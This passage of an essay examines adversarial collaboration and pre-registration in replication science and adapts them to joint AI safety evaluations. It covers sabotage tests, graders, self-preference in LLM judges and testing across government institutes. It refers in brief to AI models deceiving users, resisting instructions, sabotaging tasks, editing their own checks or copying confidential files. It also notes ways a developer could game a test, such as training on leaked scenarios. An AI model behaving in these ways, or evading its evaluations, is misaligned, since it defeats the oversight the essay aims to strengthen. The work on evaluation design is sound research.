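Baumeister and Vohs promised a new project with better-tested procedures. Vohs led it with Brandon Schmeichel, another ego-depletion researcher. Hagger and Chatzisarantis took part, but Baumeister is not among the authors. Experts on ego depletion proposed tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how effective and practical each would be. Advisers with little or no connection to the field helped with the design and statistics. One person who had not worked on ego depletion collected the data and swapped some column labels so that the analysts would not know which column held the real outcome. Vohs and Schmeichel got access only after the analysts had finished the planned tests.

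The 36 laboratories chose between two versions. In one, participants learned the habit of crossing out every "e", and those in the depletion group then had to follow harder rules. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, most of which were impossible to trace as instructed. In the other version, participants wrote a story, and those in the depletion group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then estimated answers to questions such as how many seeds are in a watermelon. The table compares the results with the 2016 results.

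| Test | Laboratories | Participants analysed | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 replication | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| Follow-up: crossing out letters | 20 | 1,216 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Follow-up: restricted writing | 16 | 1,245 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Follow-up: both versions | 36 | 2,461 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The proponents' choice of tasks changed the pooled result very little. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) calculated that the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as under their prediction of an effect around 0.30. This time it was also harder to blame the manipulation, because participants in the depletion groups reported much more effort on their first task, and somewhat more fatigue, compared with controls. The restricted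 writing task produced by far the larger difference in effort between groups, but the smaller effect on self-control.

The exclusion rules were still open to dispute. The analysts removed 30% of the 3,531 participants under criteria set in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains in his essay that an editor made a many-labs team bury a positive analysis in an online supplement. If he means this study, the complaint is overstated, because its abstract reports the full-sample result.

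The project produced some agreement, since two prominent proponents published a null result under their own names, but it did not end the dispute. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, an opinion article, argued that the new test had not settled the question either. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, a different project with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, used other tasks and found a small but significant effect of 0.10. Baumeister also cites a many-labs study from 2025 that found a considerably larger effect. Some procedures may cause depletion while others don't, but in 2021 the procedures the experts preferred did little better than the task they had rejected.

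### An objection to a camera

In 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or in their lips, which produces a pout. The teeth group rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale than the lips group did, which supported the idea that facial expressions influence emotions.

*Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories. Strack supplied the original materials and made early suggestions but declined to review the final protocol. He named several experts who could review it instead, and one of them, Ursula Hess, vetted it in detail. The laboratories tested 2,533 people and kept 1,894 after exclusions. The difference between the groups was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

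The researchers disclosed several ways the replication differed from the original. They chose new cartoons after testing them on students, gave the instructions by video to limit the experimenter's influence, and filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly. After the results were known, Strack objected to the camera, among other things, in *Reflection on the Smiling Registered Replication Report* (2016). He argued that people who know they are being filmed may pay less attention to their own feelings, which could suppress the effect.

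Both sides had reasonable concerns. A critic could have said that participants were holding the pen wrongly if no camera had recorded them, but the camera may have disturbed the experiment. Hess's approval could not settle this for Strack, because he had never agreed to be bound by another expert's judgment.

Unlike many objections to failed replications, this one led to a testable prediction. In *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) ran the pen experiment with and without a camera and found the effect only without one. That supports Strack, though their experiment was far smaller than the replication.

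Researchers who disagreed about the facial-feedback hypothesis later formed the Many Smiles Collaboration and jointly worked out the conditions in which the effect should be easiest to find. *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (Coles, March et al., 2022) tested 3,878 participants in 19 countries and found that people felt happier when they copied a smiling face or followed instructions to move the relevant muscles. The evidence for the pen method was less conclusive. The sceptics were therefore right to doubt the famous experiment, but its failure did not refute the broader hypothesis, as its defenders had argued. Arguing over the 2016 data could not have shown this, because all 17 laboratories had used the pen and the camera.

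### Protocols that nobody could finish

A protocol can also fail because the people who know how to run the experiment don't help. The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues explain why in *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021).

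None of the 193 experiments had a published description detailed enough to write a protocol from, so the organisers had to contact the original authors every time. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply. The organisers could not get the data they needed to plan sample sizes for 68% of the experiments. When laboratory work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes even though reviewers had approved them, and the teams could make only 41% of those changes.

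Not all of the 143 experiments are missing because of a refusal to cooperate. Still, the project shows that when a replication depends on answers from the original researchers, they can stop it by ignoring an email, even without a formal veto. It also shows that a protocol approved on paper still needs a trial run.

### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers have more reason to ask for expert help than the Many Labs results suggest. Revised protocols hardly changed the average effect in those psychology studies, but small changes to instructions or software can change an AI model's score a great deal, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 tutoring test. A model's developer is likely to know about such effects before anyone else.

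The following practices are inferences from psychology and cancer biology. There is no public record of AI developers combining them in a joint evaluation.

A should first send B its draft protocol and a few sample scenarios, and B should reply by a fixed date with recommended settings, tools and formats. If B doesn't reply, A proceeds with its best attempt and reports that B gave no advice. This would prevent B from blocking the test with the kind of silence that held up the cancer project. Before the full test, both sides should do a small trial run to find crashes and misunderstandings, and agree on which faulty runs to discard.

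The developers should put their approval in writing, and in more detail than a signature. When the organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology recorded whether original authors endorsed a replication, they relied on what the replication teams believed those authors thought. Baumeister and Vohs's approval was no clearer. To avoid both problems, each developer could answer four questions:

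- Do you object to running this test?
- Do you consider it a fair test of the stated threat?
- Are the prompts, tools and settings suitable for your model?
- Which features could make you reject the result, and in which direction would each one change it?

B could then allow A to run the test but say it measures sabotage poorly. That would be more useful to readers than a refusal or a reluctant yes. A named person with authority to speak for the company should give the answers, since Hess's approval did not commit Strack.

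Objections that depend only on the design should be due before the first full run. B could still object later if something unexpected turned up in the data, such as a tool failing halfway through, but the report should give the date of each objection. Readers could then give less weight to a complaint that B could have made earlier. A strict ban on late objections would be a mistake, because Strack's objection came late and led to useful research.

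When the developers can't agree on a feature of the protocol, they can run the test both ways, as Ebersole and colleagues did. Suppose B says that A's software confuses its model and inflates the failure rate. In an invented example, the model fails 80 of 1,000 runs with A's software and 30 of 1,000 with B's. The difference is five percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000) ≈ 0.010

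or about one point. B's objection therefore has strong support. If the model had failed 75 runs with B's software, the difference would have been half a point, well within chance, and the choice of software would not have explained A's result. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If they all come from a handful of scenarios, the real uncertainty is greater.

Even a clear difference would not show which version is right. B's software might remove a source of confusion, or it might contain a warning against sabotage that customers' software would lack. To find out, the developers would need to change one feature at a time, as Noah and colleagues did when they changed only the camera. They could reserve part of the budget for these follow-up tests and ask anyone who objects after seeing the results to predict what the follow-up will show.

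### Where the comparison with psychology fails

Psychologists who discovered an effect want a replication to find it, so they will usually ask for a more sensitive test. B, by contrast, wants a sabotage test to find nothing, so its suggestions may make the test less sensitive. A's position is closer to the psychologists', because it nominated the threat and expects the test to reveal it. B's advice on prompts and tools is most trustworthy when it makes a dangerous ability easier to detect. If B proposes a change that would lower its model's failure rate, A has good reason to keep the original version as well.

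For the same reason, a protected test should not need B's approval. An arbiter could decide whether a disputed setup was technically unfair without ruling on whether the threat was important. If the arbiter found no technical fault, the test would go ahead with B's objection on record.

The null results from Many Labs 4 and 5 are also a poor guide to AI testing, because the effects those studies looked for may not exist. Testers have already seen AI models resist instructions, deceive users and solve hacking puzzles under some conditions. A test that finds nothing could still have missed an ability the model has, so the quality of the protocol matters more here.

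B could also let the sabotage scenarios it reads into its model's training data, even unintentionally, whereas a psychologist who reviews a protocol can't teach thousands of future participants how to respond. The developers should therefore freeze the version of the model to be tested before B sees the protocol. B could approve the general design and a few examples, while A or an outsider withholds the scenarios for the real test. Because B would not have read the full test, it would need the right to inspect the remaining scenarios after the runs and object to any that did not match the approved design.

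## Fixing predictions and pass marks in advance

Two developers can approve the same protocol and still argue afterwards about what the results mean. If developer B's model fails 6% of developer A's sabotage runs, B can call that rate low while A calls it high. They can also argue about which runs to count, as the two sides in Many Labs 4 argued about which sites to count.

Pre-registration is meant to prevent such arguments. Researchers usually file their plan with a public registry, which records the date, before they examine any data. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to the practice, explains that the plan can stay private for an embargo period and that readers can later compare it with the published paper. In the Registered Report publishing format, a journal also sends the plan out for review before the study begins. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises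 to publish the paper whatever the results.

The practice is rare in AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", although the same study found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), publishers of AI research do not require it. Some newer reporting standards encourage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risks, expects developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether the designers of an evaluation registered their plan before building it.

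There is no public record of rival AI developers registering a joint evaluation, so the procedure below is adapted from psychology, neuroscience and a few AI studies by single teams.

### What to write down

| Item | What the developers record | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version | Swapping in a patched model halfway through |
| Access | The interface, active filters and reasoning settings | Testing a setup that neither side had in mind |
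| Prompts and tools | The full text, software and settings | Rewording prompts until the model fails |
| Runs | The number per scenario and when testing stops | Continuing until the result looks right |
| Grader | The person or program, its instructions and version, and how to resolve disagreements | Replacing a grader that gives unwelcome scores |
| Exclusions | Which runs to discard and how to count refusals | Dropping inconvenient runs |
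| Pass mark | The highest acceptable failure rate | Moving the mark once the score is known |
| Commitments | What each side will say about each possible result | Deciding later that the test didn't matter |

Even small details, such as how developers count refusals, can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model fails 24 of 400 runs and refuses to take part in another 80. Its failure rate is 6% if refusals count as safe behaviour and 7.5% if the developers exclude them (24 of 320). With a pass mark of 7%, the model passes only if refusals count as safe. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to choose a rule for refusals in advance, along with the grader's instructions and version.

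The template also includes a question about how many prompts the researchers tried during development and on which models. Testing fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one may be legitimate, but readers need to know about it. This disclosure matters more between rivals, because A may have kept the version that B's model handled worst.

Software can enforce some of the plan. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a program checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if the identifier did not match the registered one. This would catch an accidental switch to a newer version, but not a developer that altered its model and kept the same identifier. The partners would still have to trust each other on that or ask an outsider to check.

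### Pass marks and the three verdicts

Each developer can register its own pass mark without having to agree on one, and the report can compare the result with both. Suppose A tolerates a failure rate of 5% on the sabotage test and B tolerates 10%. B's model fails 24 of 400 runs, or 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 8.3%. The whole interval is below B's mark, so the model passes by B's standard, but A's mark falls inside the interval, so the result is unresolved by A's. Neither side's priorities dominate this stage, and readers can see how much the conclusion depends on whose standard they accept.

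Comparing two models requires a different number, the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the developers register five percentage points and agree on three verdicts:

- **Different:** the whole 95% interval for the difference is above 5 or below −5.
- **No difference that matters:** the whole interval is between −5 and 5.
- **Unresolved:** anything else.

They run the test 400 times on each model. The first model fails 24 runs (6%) and the second fails 40 (10%), a difference of four points. The standard error of the difference is

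√(0.06 × 0.94/400 + 0.10 × 0.90/400) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. The interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.3 to 7.7. The table compares this result with two others, all invented.

| Failures out of 400 | Difference in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 26 | 0.5 | −2.9 to 3.9 | No difference that matters |
| 24 and 40 | 4 | 0.3 to 7.7 | Unresolved |
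| 24 and 64 | 10 | 5.7 to 14.3 | Different |

Without a registered rule, both companies could describe the middle result accurately and still mislead their readers. The first model's developer could announce a statistically significant lead, because the interval excludes zero. Its rival could reply that the measured gap was smaller than the five points both sides had said mattered. But the data do not show whether the true gap is above or below five points.

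More runs would narrow the interval only slowly. With 1,600 runs of each model and the same failure rates, it would be 2.1 to 5.9, so the verdict would still be unresolved. The developers would need about 5,600 runs of each to bring the upper end below five. Before they start, they should estimate how many runs they need and decide whether they can add more later. If they check the verdict after every hundred runs and stop when one of them likes it, the 95% interval's error rate will no longer be 5%. It would be safer to plan a single extension and use a higher confidence level at both checks.

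### Sealing predictions and test items

Developers may also want to hide their predictions from each other. If A sees that B expects a failure rate of 8%, A may adjust its own prediction. B may not want to reveal where it thinks its model is weak until testing is over.

A company can use a hash to commit to a prediction without revealing it. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The company publishes the string before testing and the file afterwards, so anyone can run the function on the file and check that the strings match. The physics study used SHA-256 to fix its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading programs, and an automatic check recomputed the string whenever anyone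 changed the project.

If A's file contains only a whole-number percentage, B can discover the prediction by hashing all 101 possibilities and finding the match. A can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. A hash carries no date, so A also needs to publish it somewhere that records one. A could still cheat by hashing ten different predictions and revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, the partners should exchange exactly one hash each per test and treat a file that its owner refuses to reveal as a wrong prediction.

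The same method can keep test scenarios secret while the rules are public. A registers the kind of scenario it will use, the number of scenarios, the grading rule and the pass marks. It then combines each scenario with its own random string and publishes a hash of the result. After the runs, B inspects the scenarios and checks them against the hashes to confirm that A didn't replace any. If A wants to keep most of them unpublished for reuse, an outsider can pick a random sample for A to publish.

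This secrecy is limited if A tests B's model through B's servers, because B could store the scenarios and train its next model on them. A would have to treat those scenarios as exposed unless B gave it a way to run the model privately.

Researchers can also register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is about researchers who try different models and settings until they get the result they want. Its team developed a protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to the first eligible model released after that, Grok 4.20. Under this rule, A could not choose its tests by trying them on the model it was about to evaluate, but it could still guess likely weaknesses from the model's predecessors. B would also have time to train against the published rules, so A would need to keep the scenarios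 secret.

### A registered test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium's study of consciousness shows how much pre-registration can settle between committed opponents. One side supported global neuronal workspace theory, associated with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. It holds that people become conscious of something when a network including the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it across the brain. The other side supported Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect the physical basis of consciousness to be mainly at the back of the cortex.

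Supporters of the global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers to agree on predictions, methods and interpretations. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible results into those that would support a theory, those that would count against it, and those that would count against it less conclusively because the methods might be at fault. The consortium filed its registration under embargo and made it public later, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

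In the experiment, 256 people watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols while looking for particular targets. Each image lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, on 120 participants and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, on 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

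Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They used a third of the usable MRI and magnetic recordings to refine their methods, added the refined methods to the registration, and reported results from the remaining two-thirds. They did not split the electrode data this way because such recordings are rare. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

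| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed the type of image, but the front revealed little or nothing about its orientation |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the experience | Brief bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but not for orientation; prefrontal bursts at the start but not the end |
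| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and specialised visual areas, briefly | The registered measure supported neither theory |

The missing burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded bursts at both the start and the end. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The failure of integrated information theory's third prediction was less conclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

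Registration also limited what the researchers could claim. When their planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, they tried another that was less sensitive to noise. Its results on the electrode data fitted workspace theory and counted against the rival theory. The researchers reported these results but labelled them exploratory. If they had been free to choose a measure afterwards, they could have presented the results as a win for workspace theory.

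The consortium did not declare a winner. Ferrante and colleagues invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves and wrote that the field urgently needed a formal way to combine results from different measures.

#### How each side responded

Both sides published responses alongside the results. Tononi and two colleagues counted the first two predictions as successes and said the third quite possibly failed because there were too few electrodes. They also objected that the consortium had loosened a registered rule about which electrodes to include. The consortium had disclosed this change and reported that using only active electrodes gave similar results.

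Dehaene emphasised the burst at the start and suggested that the burst at the end was missing because participants had never consciously noticed the images disappear. The plan that Melloni and colleagues published had already specified that a burst at the end was expected only "if this offset is consciously detected". A separate memory test indicated that people were conscious of the images, but not whether they had noticed them disappear, so the two sides had no way to check the condition they had registered.

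Another defence was that the failed predictions were not central. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a commentary defending workspace theory, argues that the experiment could not test the theory's "most central predictions" because it used only clearly visible images. Those predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This describes the experiment fairly, but everyone knew it beforehand, because the plan left that comparison to a second experiment.

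Some outsiders also doubted that the predictions were central. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, a philosophical analysis, calls all three "quite peripheral", but *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, treats the missing burst and the missing synchrony as failures of central predictions. The registration had weighted the predictions differently and marked the one about synchrony as critical for both theories, though a prediction can be critical to an experiment without being essential to the theory being tested.

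Adversarial collaborations may be especially prone to this problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a different collaboration, points out that organisers look for tests on which every theory makes a prediction, and may have to settle for subjects peripheral to some of the theories. AI developers could similarly choose a test that both find acceptable and neither finds important. Protected tests reduce that risk because the nominating side doesn't need its partner's agreement.

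The collaboration did not end the wider dispute. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts had signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamentals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth welcomed the study and said the best hope for such a project was that "other people may change their minds". Changing other people's minds may be enough for AI developers, because their results also matter to customers and regulators.

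Later projects have extended the approach. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. A separate collaboration, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, has chosen in advance a statistical method for weighing the theories' predictions, which Cogitate did not do.

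### What each result commits each side to say

Two developers could avoid some of Cogitate's difficulties by answering three questions before each test runs. How much would a failure change each developer's view of the model? What conditions must hold for the result to count, and who will check them? How will they know that the test can detect the problem? To answer the last question, they could also run the test on a model deliberately trained to sabotage tasks. If the test doesn't catch that model, a clean result is weak evidence that B's model doesn't sabotage tasks.

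They would then write the sentences they will publish. Here is an invented example for A's sabotage test, measured against A's pass mark.

| Result | A's statement | B's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely above the mark | "B's model failed our test." | "Our model failed a test that we accepted as fair." |
| Interval entirely below the mark | "B's model passed our test." | "Our model passed. This does not show that it is safe in other conditions." |
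| Interval includes the mark | "The test did not settle whether B's model meets our standard." | The same sentence |

These statements would prevent A from hinting at danger after a pass and B from dismissing the test after a failure. If B does not accept the test as fair, it can say so in its statement, but it must give its reasons before the results are known. Either side can later add an explanation below the agreed sentence. Registration makes it easy to see when a company changes its position, though it cannot make a company change its mind.

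### When the plan and the report disagree

A claim of pre-registration is worth little if nobody checks it. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, John Protzko and colleagues argued that new findings about social behaviour could be highly replicable. They had studied 16 new findings using pre-registration and other recommended practices, and reported a success rate of 86%. *Registered report* cited the paper as evidence that such practices work.

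The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after two other researchers raised concerns. According to the *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors found that the authors had not pre-registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper stated that they had. The editors also found that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and reported data and analyses incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the whole project as pre-registered, but they disputed the other concerns.

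Two AI developers could easily make a similar mistake by registering 20 tests in detail and then announcing that one model is "safer overall" without having registered a rule for combining the tests. They would need to register the headline claim too, or agree not to make one.

Undisclosed departures from a registered plan are common. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found that all but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, four of the papers checked, or 28%, either kept to the plan or disclosed all their changes.

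The evidence that pre-registration improves psychology is also mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 209 academics and found no strong evidence that pre-registration made them trust results more.

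These results should lower expectations. However, few readers of a psychology paper compare it line by line with its registration, whereas rival developers in a joint evaluation have the expertise and motive to check each other's work this way.

#### The deviation log

Departing from a plan is sometimes right. A server may fail, or a grading rule may turn out to be wrong, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 test that marked models as failing when they stopped writing verse to help with a medical emergency. The developers should record each departure in a deviation log, which both can read and add to. Each entry would give:

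- the date and the registered rule
- what the testers did instead, and why
- which results each side had already seen
- the result under the original rule and under the new one, where both are possible

The third item matters most. If the testers discard 12 runs because a server crashed, before anyone has seen any scores, readers have little reason to be suspicious. If A proposes discarding the same 12 runs after learning that they favoured B, readers should look closely at the result with those runs included.

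The developers should leave the original registration unedited, as the physics study's rules require even when a researcher finds a flaw in it. If both developers agree that a rule was wrong, they can report the corrected result beside the registered one. If only one does, the registered result stands until an arbiter considers the objection.

Cogitate's log is a useful example. Ferrante and colleagues listed eight departures from the plan, plus six smaller departures or inconsistencies that they found during peer review. One entry explains that they had hoped to recruit 50 epilepsy patients but had only 34, so they kept three whose performance on the task fell slightly below the registered minimum. Critics who disagree with that decision can find it, and the reason for it, in the log.

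### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Fixed criteria can miss behaviour the evaluators did not foresee. For example, if a test counts how often a model edits the checks on its own work, a model that leaves the checks alone but copies confidential files to another computer gets a perfect score. Open-ended investigations like the ones Anthropic ran in 2025 can catch such behaviour, and a joint evaluation would be worse without them.

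Developers can still look for such behaviour under pre-registration, but they must separate confirmatory findings, which answer a registered question under a registered rule, from exploratory findings, which include everything else they notice. The study that registered its protocol before the next model's release treated the result for Grok 4.20 as confirmatory and those for five later models as exploratory.

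A long enough search will find something by chance. Suppose developer A compares two models on 40 kinds of behaviour and the models do not really differ on any of them. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, A should expect two "significant" differences on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87%. A could then publish one of these differences as though it had set out to test for it.

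An exploratory finding can still be serious. One authentic transcript of a model copying confidential files shows that the model can do this, and its developer should respond without waiting for a registered study. But a single transcript is weak evidence of how often the model does this, or whether it does so more often than its rival. To find out, the developers would write a test for the behaviour, register it and run it on both models in new scenarios. They could set aside part of the budget for this before the evaluation begins.

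One side's priorities can also dominate the exploratory part of a report. If A spends 200 hours looking for problems in B's model and ten hours looking for them in its own, it will probably find more in B's. The developers should therefore register in advance how much they will search, giving each model the same number of hours or conversations, and record how many conversations they read. They can leave open what the investigators look for.

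## When the same results are scored differently

Two developers can agree on a test, run it as registered and still dispute the failure rates, because those rates depend on how a grader scores the transcripts. In 2025, OpenAI blamed its automatic grader for most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests, after staff read a large selection of the errors by hand.

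The grader passed blunt refusals but often failed models that declined or redirected a request more subtly. When a user asked for help disguising housing discrimination, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

OpenAI's correction favoured a competitor, which makes it more credible. But if staff read only the answers the grader had marked as failures, they could not have found harmful answers it had passed. OpenAI also did not report the grader's error rate for each model on this test, so readers can't recalculate the scores.

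### How grading errors create a gap

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real failure, or it can raise a false alarm by failing a safe answer. If f is a model's true failure rate, s is the share of real failures the grader catches and e is the share of safe answers it wrongly fails, then

reported rate = s × f + e × (1 − f)

In an invented example, developer A's model and developer B's model each truly fail 3% of runs, and the grader catches every real failure. It also wrongly marks as failures 1% of the safe answers from A's model and 6% of those from B's.

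- **A's model:** 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97 ≈ 4.0%
- **B's model:** 0.03 + 0.06 × 0.97 ≈ 8.8%

The models are equally safe, but their reported rates differ by almost five percentage points. With a pass mark of 5%, A's model would pass and B's would fail. With 400 runs of each model, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 8.2 points, which already excludes the true gap of zero. More runs would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

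When failures are rare, false alarms distort the reported rates more than missed failures do, because the grader has many more safe answers to misjudge. If it missed a fifth of the real failures, each model's rate would fall by only 0.6 points, whereas the false alarms add 5.8 points to the rate for B's model. About two-thirds of the failures reported for B's model are safe answers, compared with a quarter of those for A's.

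Using the same grader for both models does not prevent this, as OpenAI's jailbreak scores show.

### Graders that favour their own family

An AI model used as a grader may favour answers from models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of models that anyone can download. A grader from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No grader judged its own answers.

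To look for bias, the researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared how the graders scored them. Checking whether each grader scored its own family above the others would mostly have measured quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen grader seemed to favour Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi grader seemed unbiased. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counting as half a win.

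| Family that wrote the answer | Its own family's grader | Average of the other graders | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

All four graders favoured their own family. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the graders, token by token, as text from the others. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though the researchers do not treat this as proof of causation.

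If graders favor answers that feel familiar, removing the models' names will do little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked the same answer. Even Qwen did, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

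The size and direction of the bias vary. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the GPT models it tested and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38% to +90%. For answers about images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports relatively strong bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak bias in GPT-4o. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction and would have to measure the bias of the grader they plan to use.

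These studies mostly concern answer quality, and many of the models in them are older or smaller than those leading developers now sell. A 7.6-point advantage in head-to-head comparisons also does not mean a 7.6-point change in a failure rate. Anthropic's use of Claude to score conversations in 2025 is therefore a plausible source of bias, but nobody has shown that it changed the results.

### The same test at different institutes

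Government institutes have more experience than companies do in running the same test at several sites. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has held joint exercises to find out why results differ.

In one joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on a public set of school maths problems. Singapore first scored it at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and found that the gap came from differences in how they extracted the model's final answer and how much text they let it write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). If Singapore had tested the model alone, it might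 have published the lower score without noticing the problem.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on a reading test and got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The US institute got the highest score, after asking the model to reason step by step and spending extra time on the instructions. Each score was correct for the prompt used, so debugging could not reconcile them.

Korea and Singapore later tested whether AI agents leak private data during routine office tasks. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on each of 11 scenarios, and counted a run as fully safe if it met every safety condition that applied. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these results:

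| Model | Fully safe in Singapore | Fully safe in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | 57% | 35% |
| Larger, open | 36% | 14% |
| Smaller, open | 14% | 3% |

The models ranked the same at both sites, but a developer that required half of all runs to be fully safe would have passed the first model in Singapore and failed it in Korea. The institutes attributed the difference to their set-ups and the software around the models. For the smallest model, the Korean site could not check 82% of the safety conditions, against 26% at the Singapore site, usually because the model never reached the step where it might have leaked something. A safety score based on the remaining conditions is weak evidence of how that model would behave if it became more competent.

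Not every difference between sites matters. In the hacking tests reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on their success, which depended far more on the choice of benchmark.

The rest of that exercise covered fraud and data leaks in nine languages. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and then people did. One model disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. People failed them for going partway, while some model graders passed them because the harm was incomplete. Both definitions of failure are reasonable, so the developers would need to choose one before testing.

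### The same data in different hands

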